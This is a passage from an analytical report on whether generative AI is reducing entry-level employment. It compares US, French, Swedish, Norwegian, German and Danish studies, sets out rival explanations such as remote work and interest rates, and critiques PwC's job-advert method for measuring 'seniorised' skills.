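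The results from the household survey are less clear. From July 2025 to September 2026, young people's employment in exposed occupations was about 12% lower in relative terms than in 2022. The number of young people in those jobs had hardly changed, but young people's employment in other occupations had grown by 8%, and so had older workers' employment in the exposed ones. When the researchers give every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the relative decline shrinks to 2% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

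Meng and Chen then ran the industry comparison on the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths. The relative declines were about 15% and 18%, before generative AI existed, so a widening gap between young and older workers in exposed jobs can have causes other than AI. In the earlier episodes, however, exposed industries also lost older workers, whereas this time older employment there seems to have held up or grown slightly. The recent gap also appeared without a recession, and it is well outside the range they found for most periods without a downturn. They conclude that they can neither attribute the decline to AI nor rule AI out as a cause.

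They also show that the same data can give two answers to whether the recent net loss comes from fewer hires or more exits, depending on how researchers count short jobs. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February counts as both a hire and a departure if researchers count every event in the quarter, but as neither if they count only people on the payroll at the end of March. Weaker hiring accounts for only about a fifth of the net loss under the first method and about three fifths under the second. The payroll study and the LinkedIn study both point to weaker hiring, but neither result means that young people in exposed jobs have become secure.

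Evidence from France also points to reduced hiring. Meng and Chen report that Palladino and colleagues (2026) found French employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts into highly exposed jobs and also ended fewer of their contracts, which is consistent with a hiring freeze. But French employers find it harder than American ones to end permanent contracts, so they might respond to almost any shock by hiring less. For Sweden, Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Swedish law gives employers reasons to keep longer-serving staff, and the Swedish researchers don't treat an age gap by itself as proof that AI replaced anyone.

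### What employers advertise

A company can also respond to AI by changing what its junior jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, tried to separate this from changes in which jobs companies advertise. They used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million US job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, and rated how much generative AI could speed up those tasks. Because each advert has its own exposure score, the study can track changes in exposure within an occupation over time.

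Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an employer can lower the average exposure score of its job adverts. Reallocation is posting a smaller share of high-scoring adverts, and redesign is rewriting adverts so that they score lower. Suppose an employer posts 50 adverts that score 0.8 and 50 that score 0.2, an average of 0.5. Reallocation to 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second would lower the average to 0.44. If the employer instead kept the original mix and redesigned the first kind to score 0.7, the average would fall to 0.45. From the third quarter of 2023, reallocation accounted for 52% of the fall in average exposure, redesign for 39%, and the two happening together for the rest.

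Employers were therefore moving away from exposed work at about the time AI tools for businesses arrived. The results by seniority fit less well with the idea that AI mainly affects beginners. Senior adverts were more exposed than junior ones on average and changed earlier, mostly through reallocation, while junior adverts changed through a broader mix of reallocation and redesign. The method uses each kind of job's share of adverts, so it can't show whether the total number of junior openings fell. The researchers don't know which employers were using AI, and their case for its involvement rests largely on the timing.

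Counts of job adverts are easier to understand but are even weaker evidence about the cause. In 2025 figures from the job site Indeed, junior adverts were down 7% and senior adverts up 4%. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but cautious employers might also prefer experienced people in any slow market. The starting date also matters, since PwC counted more early-career adverts in 2025 than in 2018.

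### Missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (reported by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

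The 700,000 is a fall in headcount, while the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. Both figures cover all ages, so they don't show how many of the missing jobs would have gone to beginners. They are also slightly at odds with the payroll study, in which total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026. However, the figures and the study cover different groups of occupations, and the payroll sample includes only companies that stayed in the data throughout, which tend to grow faster than the rest. If white-collar work as a whole is shrinking, the payroll sample could be missing part of the decline, and young applicants would be competing with older job seekers for fewer openings.

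## Other explanations for weak graduate hiring

AI can't be the only reason recent US graduates struggle to find work, because their unemployment rate rose above the rate for the whole workforce more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the change to early 2019. By June 2026 the gap was the widest on record.

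The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the standard figures on recent graduates, meaning people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026 (New York Fed, 2026). In June it was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers (Gaines, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). The latest figure, 5.2% for the third quarter of 2026, is the lowest in more than a year (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026).

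Underemployment edged up to 42.5% while unemployment fell. Underemployed graduates work in occupations that don't usually require a degree, so some of the fall in unemployment may come from graduates settling for such jobs. The New York Fed cautions that these jobs aren't necessarily badly paid or unskilled.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Kostøl, 2026) found almost no difference in employment growth between the Norwegian occupations most and least exposed to AI. Private-sector employment grew 0.1% in the most exposed occupations between October 2022 and February 2026, and 0.3% in the least exposed. These figures count jobs, not job seekers, so they aren't directly comparable with the American rates.

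### Interest rates and pandemic overhiring

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing costs more, companies postpone expansion, and not hiring this year's graduates is an easy way to save. If higher rates were the main cause, hiring should have fallen most in the jobs most sensitive to interest rates and picked up once rates came down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for rate sensitivity hardly changes the employment gap in the payroll data between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. It could easily miss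 the effect of the 2022 increases on office work, so interest rates remain a plausible partial explanation.

One explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then needed few new ones until enough staff had left. If so, the slump should be centred on technology and end when staffing is back to normal. Technology did have a slump, but the payroll gap is essentially unchanged when the researchers leave out computing occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology companies. These results also count against the explanation that hiring fell because of a 2022 tax change, which stopped US companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

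The tech sector is also too small to explain most graduates' difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that the information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates, and all high-tech industries together employ about 10%.

### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train from a distance. A manager who can't supervise a new programmer in person may prefer to hire an experienced one. If this explanation is right, young people should fare worst in jobs that people can do from home, while experienced workers in the same jobs should be largely unaffected.

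*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), an article published by the New York Fed, is the source of the claim that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. It uses the government's household survey to compare graduates aged 18 to 28 with older graduates, in occupations that can and can't be done remotely. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point in the remote-capable occupations, while older graduates' unemployment fell slightly. In the other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed again.

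The economists call the 64% a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it applies to a small rise in unemployment. The rate among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–19 and 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would account for roughly 0.4 percentage points. The calculation stops in 2024 and covers a different age group from the New York Fed's regular series, so the 64% does not apply to the two-point rise between March 2019 and March 2026.

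The economists also had data from a Fortune 500 company, where employees who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, and younger employees lost the most when they were apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it resumed hiring them, except on teams spread across several locations. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a general slump would also have reduced hiring on teams that sit together, but it comes from a single company.

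Jobs people can do from home are mostly jobs AI can help with, which makes the effects of remote work and AI hard to separate. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to do so using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts. Analysing AI exposure and remote work separately, they found that in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they put both into one calculation, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

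Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after accounting for remote work. They suspect their result differs from Lambert and Schindler's because they used different data or because they defined "junior" by age rather than by job seniority.

Separating the effects of AI and remote work depends on the few kinds of job that are exposed to AI but can't be done remotely, or the reverse. Only two remote-capable occupations are in the least AI-exposed fifth. Remote-capable jobs with fairly low exposure include family therapists and, on the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, lawyers, though PwC's index places lawyers near the top for exposure. Because the result depends so much on how a handful of occupations score, neither side has settled the matter.

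Offshoring should also affect jobs that people can do from anywhere, since an employer whose staff meet only online may as well hire an experienced person in a cheaper country. But the payroll gap also appears among jobs that can't be done remotely, where AI-exposed workers include bank tellers and receptionists. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the test is indirect because the researchers didn't count jobs that moved abroad.

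### More graduates and fewer vacancies

If universities produce more graduates than there are graduate jobs, some will end up unemployed or in jobs that don't need a degree, even if no employer cuts hiring. In 2025, the consultancy Oxford Economics said supply played a large role in graduates' difficulty finding work. NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds* quotes the firm's view that a shift in technology hiring had coincided with "strong labor supply growth".

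Extra supply can raise unemployment, but it shouldn't reduce the number of young people in a given job, so the 11% fall in young employment in the more exposed occupations needs another cause. Extra supply also doesn't explain why people without degrees are struggling. In another article in its series, the Economic Policy Institute reports that unemployment has risen over three years for both young graduates and young non-graduates. It treats this as evidence against AI as the cause, because non-graduates are considerably less likely to work in exposed jobs.

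Comparing the two groups' unemployment rates can mislead, though, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If 10 of 100 young workers are unemployed and three of them stop looking, the unemployment rate drops from 10% to about 7% without anyone finding a job. Waldron notes in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that the share of young non-graduates working or looking for work fell 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, against 0.8 points for young graduates. This may explain some of the graduates' lost advantage.

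Low staff turnover is probably the best explanation for why young people in general are struggling to find work. When an experienced worker changes jobs, someone more junior may fill the vacancy and leave another one behind, and so on down to an opening for a beginner. If the experienced worker stays, none of those openings appears. Low turnover should therefore weaken hiring across the economy, and the Economic Policy Institute finds a low hiring rate across industries, not just in those that employ many graduates. But low turnover can probably explain only part of the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs.

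### What job adverts show

The New York Fed's other study, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026), combined US job adverts collected by the data company Lightcast with Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI. It classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 out of 1, and tracked the difference in adverts between high- and low-exposure occupations from 2018 to 2025.

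The exposed occupations were already declining relative to the other group before 2022. If AI were the cause, that gap should have opened only after ChatGPT's release. The decline didn't clearly steepen after ChatGPT, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, the difference between junior and senior adverts rose and fell without a trend. The economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but isn't its main cause.

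The parallel fall in junior and senior adverts can be reconciled with the payroll data. Senior workers usually already have jobs and graduates are looking for their first, so equal cuts in adverts could leave senior employment steady while junior employment falls. Adverts also don't show who was hired, and an employer may advertise for a junior and take someone with three years' experience.

Other data on job adverts are just as hard to attribute to AI. Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) found that entry-level adverts had fallen by over 40% in jobs highly exposed to AI and by 33% in less exposed ones. Adverts for more senior jobs had fallen by 27% and 16%, so exposure made at least as much difference to senior jobs as to junior ones. Revelio reaches nearly the opposite conclusion after adjusting for industry and time, associating 10 points more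 exposure with 11% fewer entry-level adverts and 7% more senior ones. The result evidently depends a good deal on the adjustments.

International evidence is closer to the New York Fed's. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, which found that adverts for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT, but not significantly more for juniors. It also cites a study of Germany by Arntz and colleagues, who found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main driver.

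### Studies that find little or no effect

The most recent American test is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to affect a graduating class, and that any effect should show up in June, July and August, when new graduates look for work. Young graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 only with earlier summers.

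The study found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom the study calls the "sidelined unemployed", raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either. The study did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work is common.

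This counts against the prediction that AI would shut the class of 2026 out of work. It is weaker evidence against a gradual effect, because the comparison is with the previous four years, and the baseline would include any damage AI had done by 2024 or 2025. The household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise, and it counts graduates as employed even if they wanted to be analysts but are serving coffee.

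Danish data allow a more direct test because researchers can see which employers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the US, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Hiring and departures did not differ at those workplaces either. The researchers could also rule out average effects above 2% on earnings and hours. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the employers promoting it to hire fewer of them.

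The comparison is imperfect because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. An employer may also cut junior hiring because it expects AI to improve, whether or not it has told staff to use AI.

A newer Danish study suggests that AI adoption does reduce hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed companies that first used AI in 2023 and compared each company's employment with its earlier trend. Relative to companies that hadn't adopted AI, the adopters' employment had fallen 6% behind after two years and 11% by late 2025. The shortfall occurred only at companies with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came from reduced hiring. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the slowdown was clearest among younger and more educated workers.

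The two Danish results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in 2024, before most of the shortfall built up, and an effect confined to small companies might not show up in an average across all workplaces. Bonin and colleagues' result may also not be due to AI, because companies often invest in new technology when they are growing unusually fast, and such companies tend to fall below their earlier growth trend whether or not they use AI.

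American data on companies that adopt AI are also inconsistent. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall in junior employment at companies recruiting AI specialists, but Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 US companies by the finance company Ramp and Revelio Labs. According to Gaines, the study found that entry-level headcount grew 12% in the two years after adoption at the companies that invested most in AI. Fast-growing companies can afford more AI and also need more people, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

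### How both sets of findings can be true

A large fall in some occupations can leave the overall figures almost unchanged. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample. Employment in those groups then fell by 11%, which on its own would have reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss, so the total fell by only 1.9%. People trained for the shrinking occupations would notice the decline even though it would barely show up in a survey of all young workers.

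Bonin and colleagues found no clear effect of AI adoption on total Danish employment. Even in the exposed industries that did lose jobs, AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the loss. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, suggested that people whom AI adopters would once have hired had found jobs elsewhere. The effect on the talent pipeline depends on whether those jobs teach the same skills, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

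### When did the decline begin?

The timing is the strongest argument against AI as the original cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly claims for unemployment benefits to estimate the risk of unemployment for each occupational group. In the most exposed groups, the risk started rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. But the risk was at a post-pandemic low in early 2022, so part of the rise was a return to normal.

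New graduates often can't claim benefits, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the jobs most exposed to AI, and the shortfall appeared months before ChatGPT's release. David Deming, the Harvard economist whose measure of skill change PwC used, told NPR that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release. He suspects remote work is the reason.

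One result from the LinkedIn profiles fits the AI explanation better. Graduates who went into jobs exposed to AI used to find them faster than their classmates, but in 2023 and 2024 they took longer. But searches also lengthened for graduates entering highly paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem.

Those who think AI is involved don't dispute that something else started the decline, but they argue that it need not be what kept the decline going. The end of the pandemic boom, for example, can't explain why jobs exposed to AI kept losing ground after returning to their pre-pandemic position. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work also don't predict that the losses would be worst where people hand whole tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson told NPR that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

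Remote work can explain more of the continued decline than this reply suggests. If companies cut their junior intake once, in 2022, and kept it at the lower level, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds on their payrolls would keep falling for about four years as each smaller intake replaced a larger one. That process should be nearly over by the end of 2026. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, a one-off change in 2022 will be a much less likely explanation.

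Data from 2026 strengthen the case that AI is to blame only a little. The payroll gap has kept widening, and the Danish adopters have fallen further behind. But the payroll gap grew by nearly half a point a month before July 2025 and by a little over a third of a point a month afterwards, even though AI models became far more capable. Graduate unemployment also eased over the summer. Employers may be slow to act on what the models can do. In Rost and Stephany's mid-2026 survey, managers at 1,435 German companies expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all for beginners.

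## How entry-level job adverts have changed

US employers now ask beginners in AI-exposed jobs for skills such as people management and strategic decision-making, which they used to want mainly from experienced staff. This is the main finding on entry-level work in PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era*, the 2026 edition of its AI Jobs Barometer. If this is right, a count of junior adverts overstates the openings for beginners, because it includes some jobs they can't get.

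The Barometer uses job adverts from 27 countries and territories, but its finding on senior skills is based only on 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the US. PwC gets the adverts from Lightcast and treats those asking for 0 to 2 years' experience as entry-level.

### Where "seven times" comes from

PwC calls a skill "new" to an occupation if the occupation's entry-level adverts mentioned it more than 10 times in 2025 but no more than five times in 2019. It calls a skill "traditionally senior" if, in 2019, adverts for experienced workers mentioned it more than 50 times and entry-level adverts no more than five times. PwC counts these mentions of senior skills across a whole quarter of occupations, grouped by AI exposure, rather than within a single occupation.

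Suppose adverts for junior data analysts mentioned stakeholder management twice in 2019 and 60 times in 2025. The skill would count as new for that job. It would also count as traditionally senior if, in 2019, adverts in occupations similarly exposed to AI mentioned it 3,000 times for experienced staff but only four times for beginners.

In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 52% of the new skills in entry-level adverts were traditionally senior, compared with 7% in the least exposed quarter. PwC concludes from this that the most exposed entry-level jobs are seven times more likely to demand senior skills. But PwC counts each distinct skill once, whether 11 adverts mention it or 11,000, so the share could be 52% even if only one advert in a hundred asked for anything senior. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Brown stretched the claim further, describing employers as asking for "seven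 times greater what we would call seniorized skills".

The limit of five mentions is hard to reconcile with PwC's own examples, which include people management, team building and stakeholder management. Read literally, it means that in 2019 US employers mentioned people management at most five times in all their entry-level adverts for the most exposed quarter of occupations. PwC may have applied the limit to each occupation separately, or the software that picks skills out of adverts may have got better at recognising people management, in which case the software accounts for part of the change.

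Some skills could also count as traditionally senior just because adverts for experienced workers outnumber those for beginners. Suppose the exposed quarter has 6 million adverts for experienced workers and 500,000 for beginners, and one advert in 100,000 at each level mentions a particular skill. The skill would appear in 60 adverts for experienced workers and five for beginners, so it would count as traditionally senior although employers asked for it equally often at both levels. PwC acknowledges the imbalance but considers it unlikely to matter much, since it counts each skill only once. Counting each skill once doesn't solve the problem, because the imbalance affects which skills get on the list. A gap as wide as 52% to 7% probably reflects some real difference, but "seven times" is more precise than the method allows.

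### Did senior skills make junior jobs grow?

PwC also divides the entry-level adverts in the quarter most exposed to AI into seniorised roles and the rest. Between 2019 and 2025, adverts for seniorised roles rose 35%, while adverts for the rest fell 10%. PwC advises people early in their careers to "develop senior skills fast".

The PwC report doesn't make clear what counts as seniorised. Its main text refers to roles that require more than 10 new, traditionally senior skills, but the note under the chart refers to an advert with at least 10 mentions of one such skill, which hardly any advert would contain. PwC probably sorted whole occupations rather than individual adverts. By definition, the skills were almost absent in 2019, so the number of adverts asking for them would have started very low and grown many times over, not by 35%. If PwC did sort by occupation, every junior advert in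 a seniorised occupation counts towards the 35%, including those that ask for no senior skills.

The thresholds also favour growing occupations, because they are based on the number of mentions rather than the share of adverts that include them. In the invented example below, each occupation has its own senior skill, which employers ask for in 0.5% of entry-level adverts in both years.

| Occupation | Adverts, 2019 | Mentions, 2019 | Adverts, 2025 | Mentions, 2025 | "New" skill? |
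|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1,000 | 5 | 2,400 | 12 | Yes |
| Shrinking | 1,000 | 5 | 800 | 4 | No |

Employers in both occupations want the same things they wanted in 2019, but under PwC's definition, the growing occupation counts as having gained a new senior skill. If one such skill is enough for an occupation to count as seniorised, the seniorised occupation has grown 140% and the other has shrunk 20%.

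Growth alone has to be very fast to have this effect, since going from five mentions to 11 takes a 2.2-fold increase. Some occupations have grown almost that much. PwC reports that adverts for child care services managers have risen 111% since 2019, which would turn five mentions into 10 or 11. More often, growth would only make the threshold easier to reach. To go from five mentions to 11, an occupation that grew 35% needs the share of its adverts mentioning the skill to rise by about 63%, while one that shrank 10% needs a rise of about 144%. Large occupations can also reach the threshold with a very small share of adverts. In one with 50,000 entry-level adverts, 11 mentions is about one advert in 4,500.

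PwC's own examples make it hard to believe that it applied the limit of five mentions across the whole quarter. Doing so would have excluded any skill that employers were already asking of beginners in several occupations, and therefore many of these false positives.

The US edition, PwC's *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026), reports that across all levels of seniority, the occupations most exposed to AI gained 433 new skills on average and the least exposed gained 256. PwC accepts that some of this difference reflects the number of adverts, which in 2025 was 13.7 million in the most exposed quarter of occupations and 4.6 million in the least exposed. It argues that expanding roles need broader skills. That may be true, but if growth brings new skills, PwC can't also use those skills to explain the growth.

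The counting method could therefore account for some, and possibly much, of the 45-point difference between seniorised roles and the rest. PwC could test this by using shares of adverts, as it already does for net skill change. It could also sort occupations by what their adverts asked for in 2022 and measure only the growth after that. As it stands, the 35% figure is weak support for advising graduates that leadership skills will protect them from AI.

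### Flat demand in the most exposed jobs

PwC's simpler count of adverts is more useful. It tracks early-career adverts since 2012 by AI exposure, and they have flatlined only in the most exposed quartile. Early-career adverts overall more than tripled over the same period, according to figures that Dan Priest, PwC's US chief AI officer, gave Lichtenberg. Recent growth must therefore have come mainly from less exposed jobs.

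PwC warns that the chart does not show that AI is the cause, because other shocks or features of these occupations may have contributed. PwC also notes that US data drive the result. The figures cover only Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US, although the chart's title describes them as global, and about 73% of the adverts are from the US.

Adverts for exposed occupations have lagged at every level of seniority. The number of US adverts in 2025 was 1.9 times its 2012 level in the most exposed quarter of occupations and 4.7 times in the least exposed quarter. This fits the New York Fed's finding that junior and senior adverts in exposed occupations declined together. Some of the difference may reflect where employers advertise, for example if builders and restaurants moved their adverts online later than offices did. *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's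 data with official vacancy figures in four countries and found that they matched considerably better by region than by sector or by occupation, which is the comparison PwC makes.

The flat total can also be used to estimate roughly how common seniorised roles are, which PwC doesn't report. If the number of US junior adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations was about level between 2019 and 2025, the 35% rise in seniorised adverts must have offset the 10% fall in the rest. Seniorised adverts would then have made up about 22% of the total in 2019 and 30% in 2025. On this estimate, most junior adverts in exposed occupations are still in the shrinking group.

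### Headcount at exposed companies

PwC's evidence that AI may be expanding employment comes from company accounts. Between 2018 and 2025, headcount grew 52% at companies in the sectors most exposed to AI and 36% at those in the least exposed. The Barometer's introduction describes growth in the most exposed sectors as "double", but that is true only of growth since 2022, which was about 20% in the most exposed sectors and 10% in the least.

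The analysis started with 144,524 companies, each with annual turnover of at least $50 million, and ended with 52,274. PwC dropped most of the others because it couldn't match their sector to an exposure score or because figures were missing. The analysis also leaves out companies that went out of business, which PwC acknowledges creates a survivorship bias. It therefore tells readers to look at the difference between the two groups' growth rates instead of the rates themselves.

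That only helps if the bias is equal in both groups. Suppose two sectors each have 10 companies with 100 employees. In one sector, two companies fail and the other eight hire all 200 workers who lost their jobs, so the survivors grow from 800 employees to 1,000, or 25%. In the other sector, no company fails or changes size. PwC's method would show a 25-point difference in headcount growth, although total employment hasn't changed in either sector.

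Each company is given the exposure score of its sector, so an insurer that has never used AI counts as more exposed than a mining company that uses it everywhere. PwC suggests that the "superstars", the fifth of exposed companies with the fastest productivity growth, are using AI to increase hiring. But their headcount grew 44%, compared with 52% for exposed companies as a whole.

Most importantly, the figures cover employees of every age and grade. A company could stop recruiting graduates, hire twice as many experienced people instead and still raise the average. The 52% is weak evidence about AI and almost no evidence about beginners.

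### The applicant's problem

The catch-22 raised in the podcast rests on the claim that 81% of employers prioritise applied experience and 34% prioritise degrees. The 81% matches an older survey of employers for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), in which that share expected to keep using work experience to assess applicants up to 2030. In the same survey, 43% expected to keep requiring a university degree, and 34% planned to use psychometric tests. The podcast's figure for degrees may therefore be a mix-up, unless it came from another survey.

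The older survey is a poor guide to junior hiring. It covered more than 1,000 companies in 55 economies, according to the OECD's *Promoting skills-first hiring and talent management*, but it asked about recruitment in general. That includes senior jobs, such as running a factory, for which employers naturally look at work history. Companies could also choose more than one method of assessing candidates, so an employer that values experience may still insist on a degree.

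Many employers seem to want both work experience and a degree. In the *Workforce Decoded Report* from the online Western Governors University, 78% of US employers rated work experience as at least as valuable as a degree, but 68% still considered degrees important. HR Dive reports that the survey covered more than 3,100 people with an active role in hiring.

PwC's count of early-career adverts probably includes jobs that new graduates can't get and leaves out some that they can. It treats an advert asking for two years' experience as entry-level, although most people straight out of university can't meet that requirement. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains that the company records years of experience only when they are available. An advert that doesn't mention experience therefore presumably falls outside PwC's count, even though it may be the most open to beginners.

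The experience employers want need not come from a permanent job. Drexel LeBow's *LeBow Early Career Skills Outlook 2026* (2026) found that employers judge early-career candidates mainly on internships and co-ops, which are work placements during a degree. They expect new hires to learn many of the technical skills on the job, although large employers ask for more specialised skills than smaller ones. This eases the catch-22, but it means students have to compete earlier, for placements. A student who has to work in a shop over the summer to pay rent may have plenty of work experience but no internship or co-op.

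### Requirements or wish lists?

Lightcast's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* cautions that adverts reflect only what employers choose to include. The changes in adverts therefore don't show that juniors in exposed jobs now do senior work. An employer can ask for strategic decision-making and then hire someone without that skill, and the advert stays in the data.

Employers might ask for more only because they have plenty of applicants. If so, the extra requirements should disappear when hiring picks up. Fashions in wording change too, and "works well with clients" in a 2019 advert may have become "stakeholder management" by 2025, particularly if an AI model drafted the new version. Two of PwC's examples of senior skills, mentorship and team building, are also things that employers offer to new recruits. If software mistook an offer of mentorship for a requirement, it would overstate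 what the employer was asking for.

It is hard to know how common such mistakes are because, as Workshift's *Job Postings Aren’t Jobs* points out, the companies selling advert data don't publish their error rates. Workshift cites a 2014 study in which even the most reliable fields were 70% to 80% accurate, though the number of adverts rose and fell with official vacancy figures. Adverts are therefore probably a better guide to how much employers are hiring than to the skills they need.

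Surveys of employers give some independent evidence that the work itself has changed. In Strada's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, 42% of employers said AI had increased the analytical and judgement-based responsibilities in entry-level jobs, 41% said it had reduced routine or administrative tasks, and only 20% saw no meaningful change. The share reporting more analytical work was 60% in technology and 28% in hospitality, leisure and the arts. These are managers' impressions, and some may be repeating what they have read about AI. But the difference between industries is consistent with PwC's finding that jobs exposed to AI have changed most, although the gap is about two to one rather than PwC's seven to one.

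A third of the employers also told Strada that AI had reduced foundational or skill-building tasks in entry-level jobs. Adverts are unlikely to show this change, because they seldom say what a recruit will learn on the job.

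## How junior work produces future leaders and specialists

The forecast of a shortage of leaders and specialists depends on four premises:

1. People acquire senior judgement through years of junior work.
2. If companies hire fewer juniors now, fewer people will be ready for senior posts in five to ten years.
3. Companies won't easily be able to hire the missing people from elsewhere.
4. They will still need them.

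The second premise is mostly arithmetic. The others are claims about how people learn, how job markets work and what AI will be able to do. The fourth premise is the least certain.

### The case from the Forum's interviews

The leaders who answered Humphries's question about eliminating entry-level jobs mostly argued for the first premise. Hannah Calhoon, a vice-president at the job site Indeed, said that juniors develop professional intuition by sifting through data, writing first drafts and solving routine problems. She added that a team that leaves all of this to AI "never learns how the business actually functions". Myriam Beatove of Randstad also defended the fourth premise, arguing that human judgement becomes more valuable as AI grows more capable.

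Takuya Kodama of the advertising group dentsu was less sure about the traditional route. Some of dentsu's new creative staff now use AI alongside senior leaders from the start, instead of working their way up. He said the company was "still learning what works".

Three of the four contributors work for organisations that benefit when companies hire or train people. Indeed sells job advertising, Randstad supplies staff, and the New York University dean's school sells professional courses. Humphries had also asked them to name the most serious risk, which invited warnings. None of the four estimated how much junior work it takes to produce a good senior employee.

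Surgery provides a precedent for the loss they describe. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) recounts Beane's research on the arrival of surgical robots. The expert at the console needed less help, so trainees took less part in operations and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn. Beginners can therefore lose practice without losing their jobs, though they may find substitutes for that practice.

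Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, puts the argument into an economic model. In the model, AI lets senior workers do more on their own, which raises output immediately but leaves fewer openings for beginners. Younger workers then pick up less tacit skill, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down, and long-term growth may suffer. The model shows that the premises are consistent with each other, but the size of the loss depends on how much beginners learn from the automated tasks.

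### What a smaller intake does to the supply of seniors

Suppose a firm hires 3,242 juniors in one year, and 85% of those still there stay each year. The number left after a given time is:

remaining staff = intake × (share who stay each year) ^ years

With the larger intake, the firm has about 638 potential seniors after ten years. If it hires 2,197 people instead, it has about 433. Both intakes come from PwC's US hiring plans. Cutting the intake by a third therefore leaves the firm with about 205 fewer potential seniors, also a third. The firm can make up the difference by keeping more people or promoting them sooner.

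| Intake | Stay each year | Years before promotion | Potential seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,242 | 85% | 10 | 638 |
| 2,197 | 85% | 10 | 433 |
| 2,197 | 88.4% | 10 | 640 |
| 2,197 | 85% | 7.6 | 639 |

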